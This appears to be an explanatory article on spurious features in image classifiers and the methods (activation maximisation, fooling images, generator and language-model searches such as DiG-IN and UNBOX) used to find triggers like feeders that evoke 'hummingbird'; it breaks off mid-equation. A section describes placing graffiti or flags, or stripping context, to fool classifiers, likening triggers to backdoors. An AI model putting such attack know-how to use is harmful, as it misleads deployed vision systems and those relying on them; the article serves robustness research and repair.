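# Searching beyond the dataset for concepts that trigger an image classifier

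## What a classifier responds to and what a test set leaves out

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. Engineers have built classifiers that detect pneumonia in X-rays, identify traffic signs and sort photographs by the animal or object in them. Before release, developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images they kept out of training. A classifier can do well on the test set and still respond strongly to things that its training and test images show rarely or never, such as a background, a texture or an unrelated object. Several groups of researchers have therefore built methods that search for such things directly, using optimisation, image generators and language models. The searches can expose a security weakness or an accidental association learned from the training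 photographs, and engineers can then try to repair the model before anyone relies on it.

### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers in this research were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version used since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. Another 50,000 images, 50 per class, are for validation, and in practice researchers mostly test on these. Many classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

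An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, and each unit in a layer computes one new number, its activation, from the layer before. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped these activations in GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. Its early layers respond to textures and simple patterns. Its middle layers respond to things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the activations of its final layers line up closely with the classes themselves. For the class "fireboat", a middle layer had separate clusters of activations for windows, cranes and water. On its own, the windows cluster supported "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat".

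The last step is a weighted sum. Write a₁, a₂, … aₙ for the activations in the layer just before the output. The raw score of class k, its logit, is

zₖ = wₖ₁a₁ + wₖ₂a₂ + … + wₖₙaₙ + bₖ

where training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. In ResNet-50, a mid-2010s design that many of the experiments use, n is 2,048. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

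pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat a logit as the evidence in favour of one class, and a probability as how likely that class is once softmax has weighed the evidence for all of them. The difference matters to anyone who searches for images with a high score, because a class's probability can rise when its own logit stays put and the other logits fall.

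The weighted sum includes no check that the object is in the image. If a unit responds to bird feeders and has a positive weight for "hummingbird", a feeder raises the hummingbird logit whether or not there is a bird.

### Concepts, triggers and failure modes

A concept is a visual property that people can name or recognise in a set of images, such as stripes. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) represents each concept by sample images. So does TCAV, an older method that measures how often shifting the network's activations towards a concept raises a class score. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) defines how well a single unit captures a concept as the probability that the unit's activation is higher on a randomly drawn image with the concept than on one without it. A probability of 0.5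 means no relation, and 1 means perfect separation.

The result of testing a concept depends heavily on which images without it are used for comparison. Suppose a unit responds to golden retrievers, and someone tests the guess "pembroke" (a corgi) against images of cats and birds. The guess may score well because any dog might activate the unit, while cats and birds don't. Hoang and colleagues therefore compare a concept with its near relatives, such as other breeds. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show one in GoogLeNet that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

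A trigger is a concept or image feature whose presence strongly raises a chosen output or activation. Many triggers are harmless. Stripes, for example, should raise the score for "zebra". The worrying ones are often spurious features, which correlate with a class in the training images but are not part of the object the class names.

A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which the classifier errs more often than usual. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, put this as an inequality. For a true label y and a description z,

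P(error | y and z) > P(error | y)

With y as "fly" and z as "it is on a flower", the description names a failure mode if the classifier mislabels flies on flowers more often than flies in general. They have a second version that counts only errors towards one chosen wrong label, such as "bee". (When the group of images comes out of an existing dataset, researchers call it an error slice.)

### False reports and misses

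A trigger can make the classifier report a class whose object is absent. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected web photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird in them, and ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". They call this a spurious class extension, since the classifier extends the class to images that don't belong in it.

A trigger can also make the classifier miss an object that is present. In some of the same group's photographs, a bee sits in plain view on the feeder, but the classifier still chooses "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This can happen without any loss of evidence for the bee, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a photograph has a logit of 9 for "bee" and 6 for "hummingbird", ignoring the other 998 classes. Softmax gives "bee" a probability of 95%. If adding a feeder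 to the picture raises the hummingbird logit by 4, the bee's logit is still 9, but its probability drops to 27% and the label changes to "hummingbird". A classifier can also miss an object because something else is absent. Neuhaus and colleagues recall the known case of a classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because the usual grass is missing.

A test set is poorly suited to catching false reports. Every ImageNet image is labeled with one object from a fixed list, so a photograph of an empty feeder doesn't belong in the collection. Neuhaus and colleagues did find feeders alongside the birds in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and if the rate is the same in the 50 hummingbird validation images, seven or eight of them show a feeder. "Hummingbird" is the correct answer for each of these, so associating feeders with hummingbirds doesn't lower a classifier's test score and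 may well raise it.

### What fifty images can show

Misses could show up in a test set, because the object is present and labeled, but only if some test image contains the trigger. If a feature appears independently in each image of a class with probability p, the chance that n images all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a feature that appears in 1 in 10,000 images of a class, the chance that all 50 of the class's validation images lack it is 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

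| How often the feature occurs | Absent from all 50 validation images of a class | Absent from all 1,300 training images of a large class | Absent from all 50,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60.5% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% | 27% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 88% | 0.7% |

A tester would need about 30,000 images of the class to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest of these features at least once. The last column assumes that the feature occurs at the same rate in all 1,000 classes, and even then the whole validation set holds only about five examples. If the classifier gets all five wrong, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, and the errors are scattered among the ordinary ones. A service that handles a million such images a day would receive about a hundred with the feature.

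Rates this low can easily arise. Two independent features that each occur in 1 image out of 100 occur together in 1 out of 10,000. Casper, Li and colleagues point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) that real failures often come from unusual natural features or combinations of them. Some errors are even rarer. When Wiles and colleagues used an image generator to make plain photographs of flies, a ResNet-50 labelled 0.0014% of them "bee", or about one in 71,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing the error among 50 images is about 0.07%.

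All of this assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the classifier will meet in use. For most purposes, ImageNet's images do not, because its builders typed class names and their synonyms into search engines and had paid workers vote on the results. A feature that is common in a factory camera's images might be absent from such a collection, and then a bigger test set from the same source would not help. Casper and colleagues stress that tools that explain a network by running a dataset through it have the same limit. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their own map of GoogLeNet, which they built from a million training images, can show only activations that occur in that sample.

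### How far a search can go beyond the dataset

The simplest approach is to cut up existing images. Some methods divide a class's photographs into segments, group similar segments, and treat each group as a candidate concept. Taparia and colleagues object that this tends to produce patches of zebra when one wanted stripes. The segments are also limited to what was already in the photographs.

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2021) defines a copy/paste attack as one in which inserting one natural image into another causes an unexpected misclassification. In an example from Carter and colleagues, adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changes the label to "great white shark". Whales and baseballs are both ordinary things to photograph, but hardly anyone photographs them together.

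An image generator is a model that produces images, usually from a text prompt, so no source photographs are needed. Most generators in recent work are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. A generator builds each image from a list of numbers called a latent code. Drawing many codes at random gives many images for the same prompt, but they tend to be less varied than they could be. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of classifiers that separate real photographs from generated ones, argues that ordinary sampling reaches only a limited part of what a diffusion model can produce. Its method, PROBE, uses the classifier's output to steer the generator towards images that are hard for the classifier, which exposes failures that ordinary sampling rarely finds.

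The least restricted search uses no generator and changes pixels freely. In its simplest form, activation maximisation starts from noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the chosen activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that this mostly yields fine patterns to which the network responds strongly but in which a person can recognise almost nothing. They place free pixels at one end of a spectrum, dataset examples at the other, and a search through a generator's latent codes in between. Restricting the search with a generator makes the images more realistic, but it also makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture reflect the classifier and which reflect what the generator has learned about how images look.

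How a search proceeds also depends on its access to the classifier. The pixel-by-pixel calculation needs the network's gradients, which are the rates at which an activation changes as the input changes. Methods that use gradients or inner activations are called white-box methods. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example. It passes gradients from the classifier back through a diffusion model to the text prompt, tuning the words until the images activate either an inner unit or a class output. A black-box method uses only the classifier's outputs, which are all that someone using a commercial model over the internet has. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed for this case, in which a generator renders a prompt, the classifier returns a probability, and a language model rewrites the prompt in response.

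Both groups call their methods data-free, and neither method needs the classifier's training images. But both use generators that developers trained on vast numbers of pictures from the web, which is also where ImageNet came from. So "beyond the dataset" always means beyond the particular data at hand. A generated picture may be new to the classifier's test set but quite close to something in the generator's training set. The search will probably miss anything the generator has never learned to draw, however strongly the classifier would respond to it. Generators can combine familiar things in new ways, as Wiles and colleagues note, which widens the range considerably but doesn't make it unlimited.

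Methods with different degrees of freedom and access follow much the same loop. Each proposes a candidate, which may be a patch, a latent code, a prompt or a caption. It scores the candidate by running the resulting images through the classifier and recording an activation, a probability or an error rate. It then refines the candidate, by a gradient step or by rewriting the words, and scores it again until the score stops improving. A high score on a few synthetic pictures may be due to some accident of the generator, so engineers then check the finding on images that played no part in the search, ideally real photographs with and without the suspected feature. If the finding holds, they repair the model, for instance by retraining it on images that break the association or by cutting the feature's contribution to the logit, and repeat the check.

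## How classifiers learn to respond to the wrong features

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its scores match the labels on its training images. Anything in an image that helps predict the label can come to influence the score, even if it isn't part of the labeled object. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, estimate that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show the animal on a beach and only 15% show it underwater, so sand is a fairly good guide to the label. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) finds at least one spurious attribute, such as snow-covered ground around a polar bear, in 62% of ImageNet images.

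### Why training rewards any feature that predicts the label

For each training image, the usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers this error. In the final layer, where a class's logit is the sum of weights times activations plus a constant, the weight from unit j to class k changes by

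Δwₖⱼ = η (yₖ − pₖ) aⱼ

Here η is a small step size, aⱼ is the unit's activation, pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

This formula doesn't distinguish the object's features from any others. Suppose a photograph labelled "koala" shows the animal in a eucalyptus tree, and the network gives "koala" a probability of 0.6 (all numbers here are invented). A unit that detects koala faces has an activation of 2, and a unit that detects leaves has an activation of 4 because leaves fill most of the picture. With a step size of 0.1, the face unit's weight for "koala" rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, while the leaf unit's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.16, twice as much.

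The leaves' weight for "koala" falls only when leaves appear in a picture with some other label. Even then it falls slowly if the network gave "koala" a low probability for that picture. A leafy photograph of a grasshopper to which the network gives a koala probability of 0.05 lowers the weight by 0.02, so it takes eight such photographs to undo the effect of the one koala photograph. Often the training set has no images that show the feature under another label. Neuhaus and colleagues report that hummingbird feeders appear in ImageNet's training set only in images labeled "hummingbird", so no training image lowers the feeder's weight for that class.

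The changes also shrink as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. If an easy cue already makes that probability high, further training does little to teach the network the object itself. Neuhaus and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes reliance on such cues to a "simplicity bias", a tendency of networks to settle on the simplest features that predict the label. They also mention a pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. The ImageNet class "puck" is an extreme case. The puck is tiny or invisible in most of the photographs, and the network seems to have learned ice hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

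A classifier can learn shortcuts from labelled images even when only its last layer is trained on them. CLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with text, turns an image into a list of numbers. Users can then label the image by comparing that list with CLIP's encoding of each class name, or by training a new linear layer on labelled images. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) found that the comparison with class names was more robust to a dataset's spurious correlations than the trained layer. In a test on skin lesions, the trained layer came to rely on background features.

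### How a background can outvote the object

The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified network with only three units and two classes. The photograph shows a small grasshopper among leaves, with no koala.

| Unit | Activation | Weight for "koala" | Adds to "koala" | Weight for "grasshopper" | Adds to "grasshopper" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala face | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
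| Grasshopper body | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Logit (constants set to 0) | | | **6** | | **4.2** |

The softmax gives "koala" a probability of 86%, although all the evidence for that class comes from leaves. The grasshopper unit has worked properly. If the insect had been larger in the frame, the unit's activation would have been above 2.4 and the classifier would have chosen "grasshopper".

The same weights do well on ordinary koala photographs. With a face activation of 2 and the same leaves, "koala" gets a logit of 12 and "grasshopper" gets 1.2. The problem would not show up on a test set full of koalas in trees.

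### Core and spurious features

Finding such cases in a real network requires deciding which features belong to the object. Salient ImageNet (Singla and Feizi, 2022) introduced labels for this. Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, similarly define a core feature as one that people always expect as part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. In their tests, a ResNet-50 recognised racquets from the tennis court and trains from the rails, and some images that activated the rail feature contained no train.

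As Neuhaus and colleagues describe it, Salient ImageNet examines the five individual units that contribute most to a class on average. Five people look at heatmaps and vote on whether each unit responds to the object or to something else, and the majority decides. The method identified 630 spurious features in 357 of the 1,000 classes.

The method has two weaknesses. The top five units often respond to the same thing, which leaves fewer places for units that respond to other features. For "groom", four of the five picked out much the same images, yet the voters labelled three of those units spurious and one core. A spurious label also doesn't establish that the feature can trigger the class by itself.

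### Finding 322 harmful features

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish a correlated feature, which often appears with the object, from a spurious one, which the classifier has learned to treat as evidence for the class. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent, and they designed their search to find such features.

Their method, class-wise neural principal component analysis, starts from the individual terms of the logit. For one class k, each training image of that class yields a list of 2,048 products, wₖ₁a₁, wₖ₂a₂ and so on up to the last unit, which is to say one product of weight and activation per unit. The method subtracts the class's average list and then looks for the direction in which the remaining lists vary most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If v is one of these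 directions, its contribution to the logit for an image x is

α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (length of the image's centred list along v)

The logit is exactly the sum of the contributions of all the directions, plus a constant. A feeder appears in only some hummingbird photographs, so it creates variation, and one direction lines up with it. The method could miss a cue present to the same degree in every image of a class, because that cue would end up in the constant. It could also miss a trigger that never appears in the training images, since the directions come from those images.

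To see what a direction responds to, the researchers apply activation maximisation to α, starting from a plain grey image and taking 200 steps with a limit on the total change. They use an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which is trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. The resulting image for the hummingbird direction shows a feeder but no bird.

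They kept ten of the 128 directions with the most variation in each class, choosing those whose pictures the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps of where the network responded. A direction counted as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 directions labelled spurious and removed those the two reviewers disagreed on, which left 322 in 233 classes.

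That is fewer than Salient ImageNet found, as expected from a stricter test. But Salient ImageNet had reported no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later chose for their test set, including hummingbird, freight car and koala.

### Two ways to get the wrong class

The empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" is one example of a spurious class extension. Neuhaus and colleagues also found that red flowers trigger "hummingbird", graffiti triggers "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants trigger "koala".

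A spurious shared feature appears in the surroundings of two classes of object, but more often with one of them. For example, jets of water occur with both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training images with jets are labelled "fireboat", so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". Because "fountain" is also one of the classifier's classes, ordinary test images of fountains can expose the error.

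The two patterns can overlap. Parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. A feeder can therefore lead a classifier to label pictures with no animal as "hummingbird" and to mislabel pictures of bees.

### Spurious ImageNet

The researchers then looked for real photographs that show the trigger without the object. They sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a separate public collection, by α and took the top 625 that the robust network assigned to each class. Among these, they found 77 for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car" that lacked the object but to which three ordinary classifiers also gave the class label. Because a feature found in one network misled all four, the researchers attribute the fault mainly to the training images that the networks share.

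For the test set, Spurious ImageNet, they chose 100 features from 100 classes and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that the feature was there and the object wasn't, and at least two of the four classifiers had to choose the wrong class. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, later measured how often these photographs trigger the class in individual classifiers, all of them designs from before 2022:

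| Class and trigger | ResNet-50, older weights | ResNet-50, newer weights | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird (feeder, red flowers) | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car (graffiti) | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat (water jet) | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola (houses, river) | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole (US flag) | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala (plants, trees) | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

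These rates don't measure how often a feeder in someone's garden would fool a classifier, because the set includes only photographs that had already fooled two. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem in a small check, gathering ten pictures each of feeders, of Venice-like canals and buildings, and of US flags without consulting any model. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal pictures "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Thirty pictures is a small sample, but the effect clearly doesn't depend on selecting pictures that had already fooled a classifier.

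The classifiers are compared using a score called AUC. For the hummingbird class, AUC is the probability that a classifier gives "hummingbird" a higher probability on a random test photograph of a real hummingbird than on a random photograph of the trigger alone. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630, though the set of trigger photographs favours ones that strongly activate this network. The best model trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, VOLO-D5, reached 0.882.

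Pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, mostly helped:

| Model | 1,000 classes only | 21k, then 1,000 classes | 21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| Swin-L | not tested | 0.898 | 0.820 |

The likely reason is that the larger collection has labels for some of the triggers, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on a picture of a feeder labelled "bird feeder" reduces the weight the model gives to feeders when it predicts "hummingbird". Part of the gain usually disappears when developers retrain the model on the 1,000 classes. Swin instead scores higher after retraining than before, and Neuhaus and colleagues don't explain why. Pre-training on hundreds of millions of web images worked about as well as pre-training on ImageNet-21k,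 but no better.

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still mislabel many pictures, since AUC only compares two groups of pictures. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" even though it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting as "quill", because it gave pictures of real quills even higher probabilities.

### Newer models

Many newer systems answer questions about an image instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these on the 100 ImageNet classes from Spurious ImageNet. A language model suggested cues for each class, an object detector ranked ordinary ImageNet photographs by how clearly they showed each cue, and the researchers asked each system whether the object was present. A later revision added Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026. When the object was absent,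 Qwen3.5 reported it in 18.8% of the pictures with the strongest cue and 1.9% of those without the cue. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 5.2% and 0.2%. When the object was present, Qwen3.5 recognized it 97.0% of the time with the cue and 83.3% without it. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 95.7% and 83.8%.

These gaps are for the worst cue in each class, because the researchers kept whichever one made the most difference. Pictures without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle. On the Spurious ImageNet photographs, Hosseini and colleagues report that three open models from 2024 wrongly detected the absent object in 9.5% to 12.5% of cases. This is far below most of the rates for the older classifiers, but the tasks differ because a question-answering model can answer no, while an ImageNet classifier must always name something. The Qwen3.5 model tested has only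 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models.

Even rare errors add up when the pool of images is large enough. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a web-scale collection for pictures in which three such models report an object that isn't there. Across 380 kinds of object, it found more than 950,000 of these pictures in about 19,000 groups, and the errors carried over to seven other models. Some groups are easy to explain, such as pictures of water cannons in which the models report a fireboat, but others are much harder, such as pictures of strings of beads in which they report a leopard.

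### Why a trigger is a security weakness

Someone who knows a trigger can put it in front of the camera. If the trigger is graffiti, they need only paint and a wall, whereas to make an adversarial patch they would first have to compute a pattern against a network and then print it. The attacker doesn't need access to the particular classifier, because networks trained on the same images tend to share the trigger. An attacker could also hide an object by removing its usual surroundings. Hosseini and colleagues found that Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

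Neuhaus and colleagues show that editing an existing photograph can do the same. They steered a diffusion model towards the trigger and the target class while penalising changes to the rest of the picture. Adding graffiti, but no part of a freight car, changed the robust ResNet-50's prediction to "freight car". Because the steering also pushed directly towards the class, the edits might have added other details that favour it, so the unedited photographs are better evidence that the trigger alone is enough to produce the prediction.

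Such an attack wouldn't always succeed. In the tests by MaungMaung and colleagues, a red flower triggered "hummingbird", but the same flower in another colour did not, and neither did a backpack decorated in the flower's style. They leave open whether some natural feature could work in any setting, like a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer). Flags come close, triggering "flagpole" at a rate of 95% or more in all four classifiers. An attacker who hung up a feeder would have a less reliable trigger, which fooled the ViT-B in only a third of the test photographs.

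### Isn't context legitimate evidence?

Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that people use context too. A blurred shape at a feeder is more likely to be a hummingbird than the same shape over a motorway, and a classifier that ignored this would make more mistakes. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test photographs by how strongly they showed the object and the things that usually appear with it. For 34 classifiers, accuracy was highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak, so familiar surroundings helped when the object was faint.

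How much context should count depends on where the camera is. If the shape and the feeder are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a bird = prior odds × P(shape | bird) / P(shape | no bird) × P(feeder | bird) / P(feeder | no bird)

In ImageNet the last ratio is very large, since feeders rarely appear in images with other labels. Suppose the camera always points at a feeder. The feeder is then in every frame, with or without a bird, so the ratio is 1 and the feeder provides no evidence, but the classifier still applies the weight it learned from ImageNet.

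A better objection is that an ImageNet classifier has no "none of these" option. Given a picture of an empty feeder, it has to pick a label, and "hummingbird" is arguably the best one available. This accounts for some of the false reports, but not those for the bee on the feeder or the fountain, whose correct labels were available, or those from the newer models, which could give a negative answer. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k also still have trouble telling flags from flagpoles, even though that dataset has a separate label for each.

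Context is harmful when it triggers the class without the object, or when its absence makes the classifier miss a clearly visible object. The second harm is a matter of degree, because any weight on context will change the answer for some faint or half-hidden object. Removing that weight can also cause errors. When Neuhaus and colleagues used a repair called SpuFix to cut the spurious features' contribution to the logits, the robust ResNet-50's test accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Several of the new errors were in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", where the cropped test photograph often doesn't show the object.

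## Optimising an image until the classifier responds

Neuhaus and colleagues identified the hummingbird feeder as a trigger by starting from a plain grey image and changing its pixels until one direction in the network responded. This search, called activation maximisation, doesn't need a photograph of the trigger or even a guess about what it might be. Most later white-box searches use the same loop but differ in what the optimiser can change.

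Write s(x) for the activation that an image x produces. It can be a class's logit, the activation of a unit inside the network, or the contribution of one direction to a logit. The search looks for

x* = the image x that maximises s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty on images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With λ at 0, the search can choose any pixels at all.

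### One round of the loop

The program first runs the current image through the network and records the activation. It then works backwards through the layers to find the activation's gradient at each pixel. After subtracting the gradient of the penalty, it moves every pixel a small step η in the resulting direction and starts again:

new x = x + η (gradient of s − λ × gradient of R)

Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

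An image of two neighbouring pixels, with invented numbers, can show what a penalty does. Suppose the activation is twice the left pixel's brightness minus the right pixel's brightness. The penalty is the squared difference between the two brightnesses, with λ = 2.5 and η = 0.1.

| Round | Left, right (no penalty) | Activation | Left, right (with penalty) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
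| 1 | 0.70, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70, 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.75, 0.45 | 1.05 |

Without the penalty, the contrast keeps growing until the pixels reach their brightness limits. The penalty stops the contrast at 0.3, and after that the two pixels only brighten together. The resulting image is smoother but understates the contrast that the unit responds to.

### Why free pixels end in noise

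A search with no penalty can raise the activation by making tiny changes to a great many pixels. Many ImageNet networks take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1 and affects the activation at a rate of only 0.001, upwards for some and downwards for others. Shifting every number by 0.01 (two or three grey levels out of 255) in whichever direction raises the activation then adds 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. These directions needn't form any shape across the image, so the combined changes look like static.

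In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used optimisation to produce "fooling images", which people can't recognise but a network assigns to a class with near certainty. They did this for a version of AlexNet, then a standard ImageNet classifier, and for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits.

Some of these images came from gradient ascent, but the figures below come from an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs. The search kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random and scored the result. The new image replaced the stored image for every class in which it scored higher. In one version, every pixel could change independently. In the other, a small function computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition.

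| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even with independent pixels, the search found images for 45 ImageNet classes that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

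Once someone knows the label of a patterned image, though, they can often see part of the reason for it. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. Many images repeat one motif. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that it was adding up local evidence and depended little on how the parts fit together. This is encouraging for someone looking for triggers, because the blue around the starfish is exactly the kind of thing they want to find, although it may be hard to spot in an abstract pattern.

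Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. One explanation is that ImageNet has so many of them that the network has learned them more thoroughly. The other is that an image that raises the logit of one spaniel breed tends to raise those of related breeds too, so softmax gives no single breed a high probability. A search that maximises the logit, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert distinguish from the probability, wouldn't have this second problem.

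Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network with an extra class for the fooling images they had found. It learned to recognise those images, but a new search still found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining and searching. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, while others fooled only the network that had guided the search.

### Penalties and random transformations

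Researchers first used hand-written rules to try to keep the search near real photographs. They blurred the image between steps, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), favoured images with the object in the centre, or started from an average of real photographs instead of noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also use random transformations, such as shifting the image by a few pixels before each gradient step. The steps then consistently strengthen only patterns that still trigger the classifier after small shifts.

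Each remedy affects the image in ways that don't come from the network. A total-variation penalty smooths away fine texture even if the unit responds to it, and starting from average photographs supplies a rough layout. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the most probable one under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). A penalty is therefore an assumption about which images are likely, and the resulting image reflects both this assumption and the network's response.

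Even a perfect penalty would leave a second problem, because the most probable single outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, the image with the highest score may be an extreme case, unlike any image the network will process in use.

Such extreme images often repeat a motif across the frame, as the fooling images did. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) shows an activation-maximisation picture for a concept that responds to yellow heads on birds. The picture is so full of repeated patterns that the heads are hard to make out. The paper instead connects learned concepts to an image generator, so that a user can turn one concept up or down and watch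 what changes.

### Searching a generator's latent code

A generator replaces the handwritten rules with a learned one. Instead of changing pixels, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, change the latent code y of a generator G:

y* = the code y that maximises s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs back from the chosen unit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. The last term, with λ = 0.005, discourages extreme codes. The researchers also limited each number in the code to a range based on real photographs.

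Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet pictures from the activations, or code, in one layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. When that layer was an early one, its code described small patches, so the optimiser tuned each patch independently and the results were full of repeated fragments. A later layer combines information from the whole image, including the number and position of objects. Optimising its code gave coherent objects that looked almost real.

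The pictures were best when CaffeNet was also the network under study. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, although both classify ImageNet more accurately. This is probably because the generator's code suits CaffeNet's features, though Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that gradients may travel less well through deeper networks. So a muddled picture doesn't necessarily mean that the unit responds to a muddled concept. Faces of people and animals came out badly even for CaffeNet.

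The researchers chose the optimiser settings that gave the best-looking images, but they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit.

### What DiG-IN optimises

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, apply the idea to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model trained on a far wider range of pictures. Write z for its starting noise. At each denoising step t, the model estimates the noise twice, once with an encoding Cₜ of the prompt and once with an encoding ∅ₜ of an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the image follows the prompt more closely:

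noise estimate = ε(Cₜ) + w (ε(Cₜ) − ε(∅ₜ))

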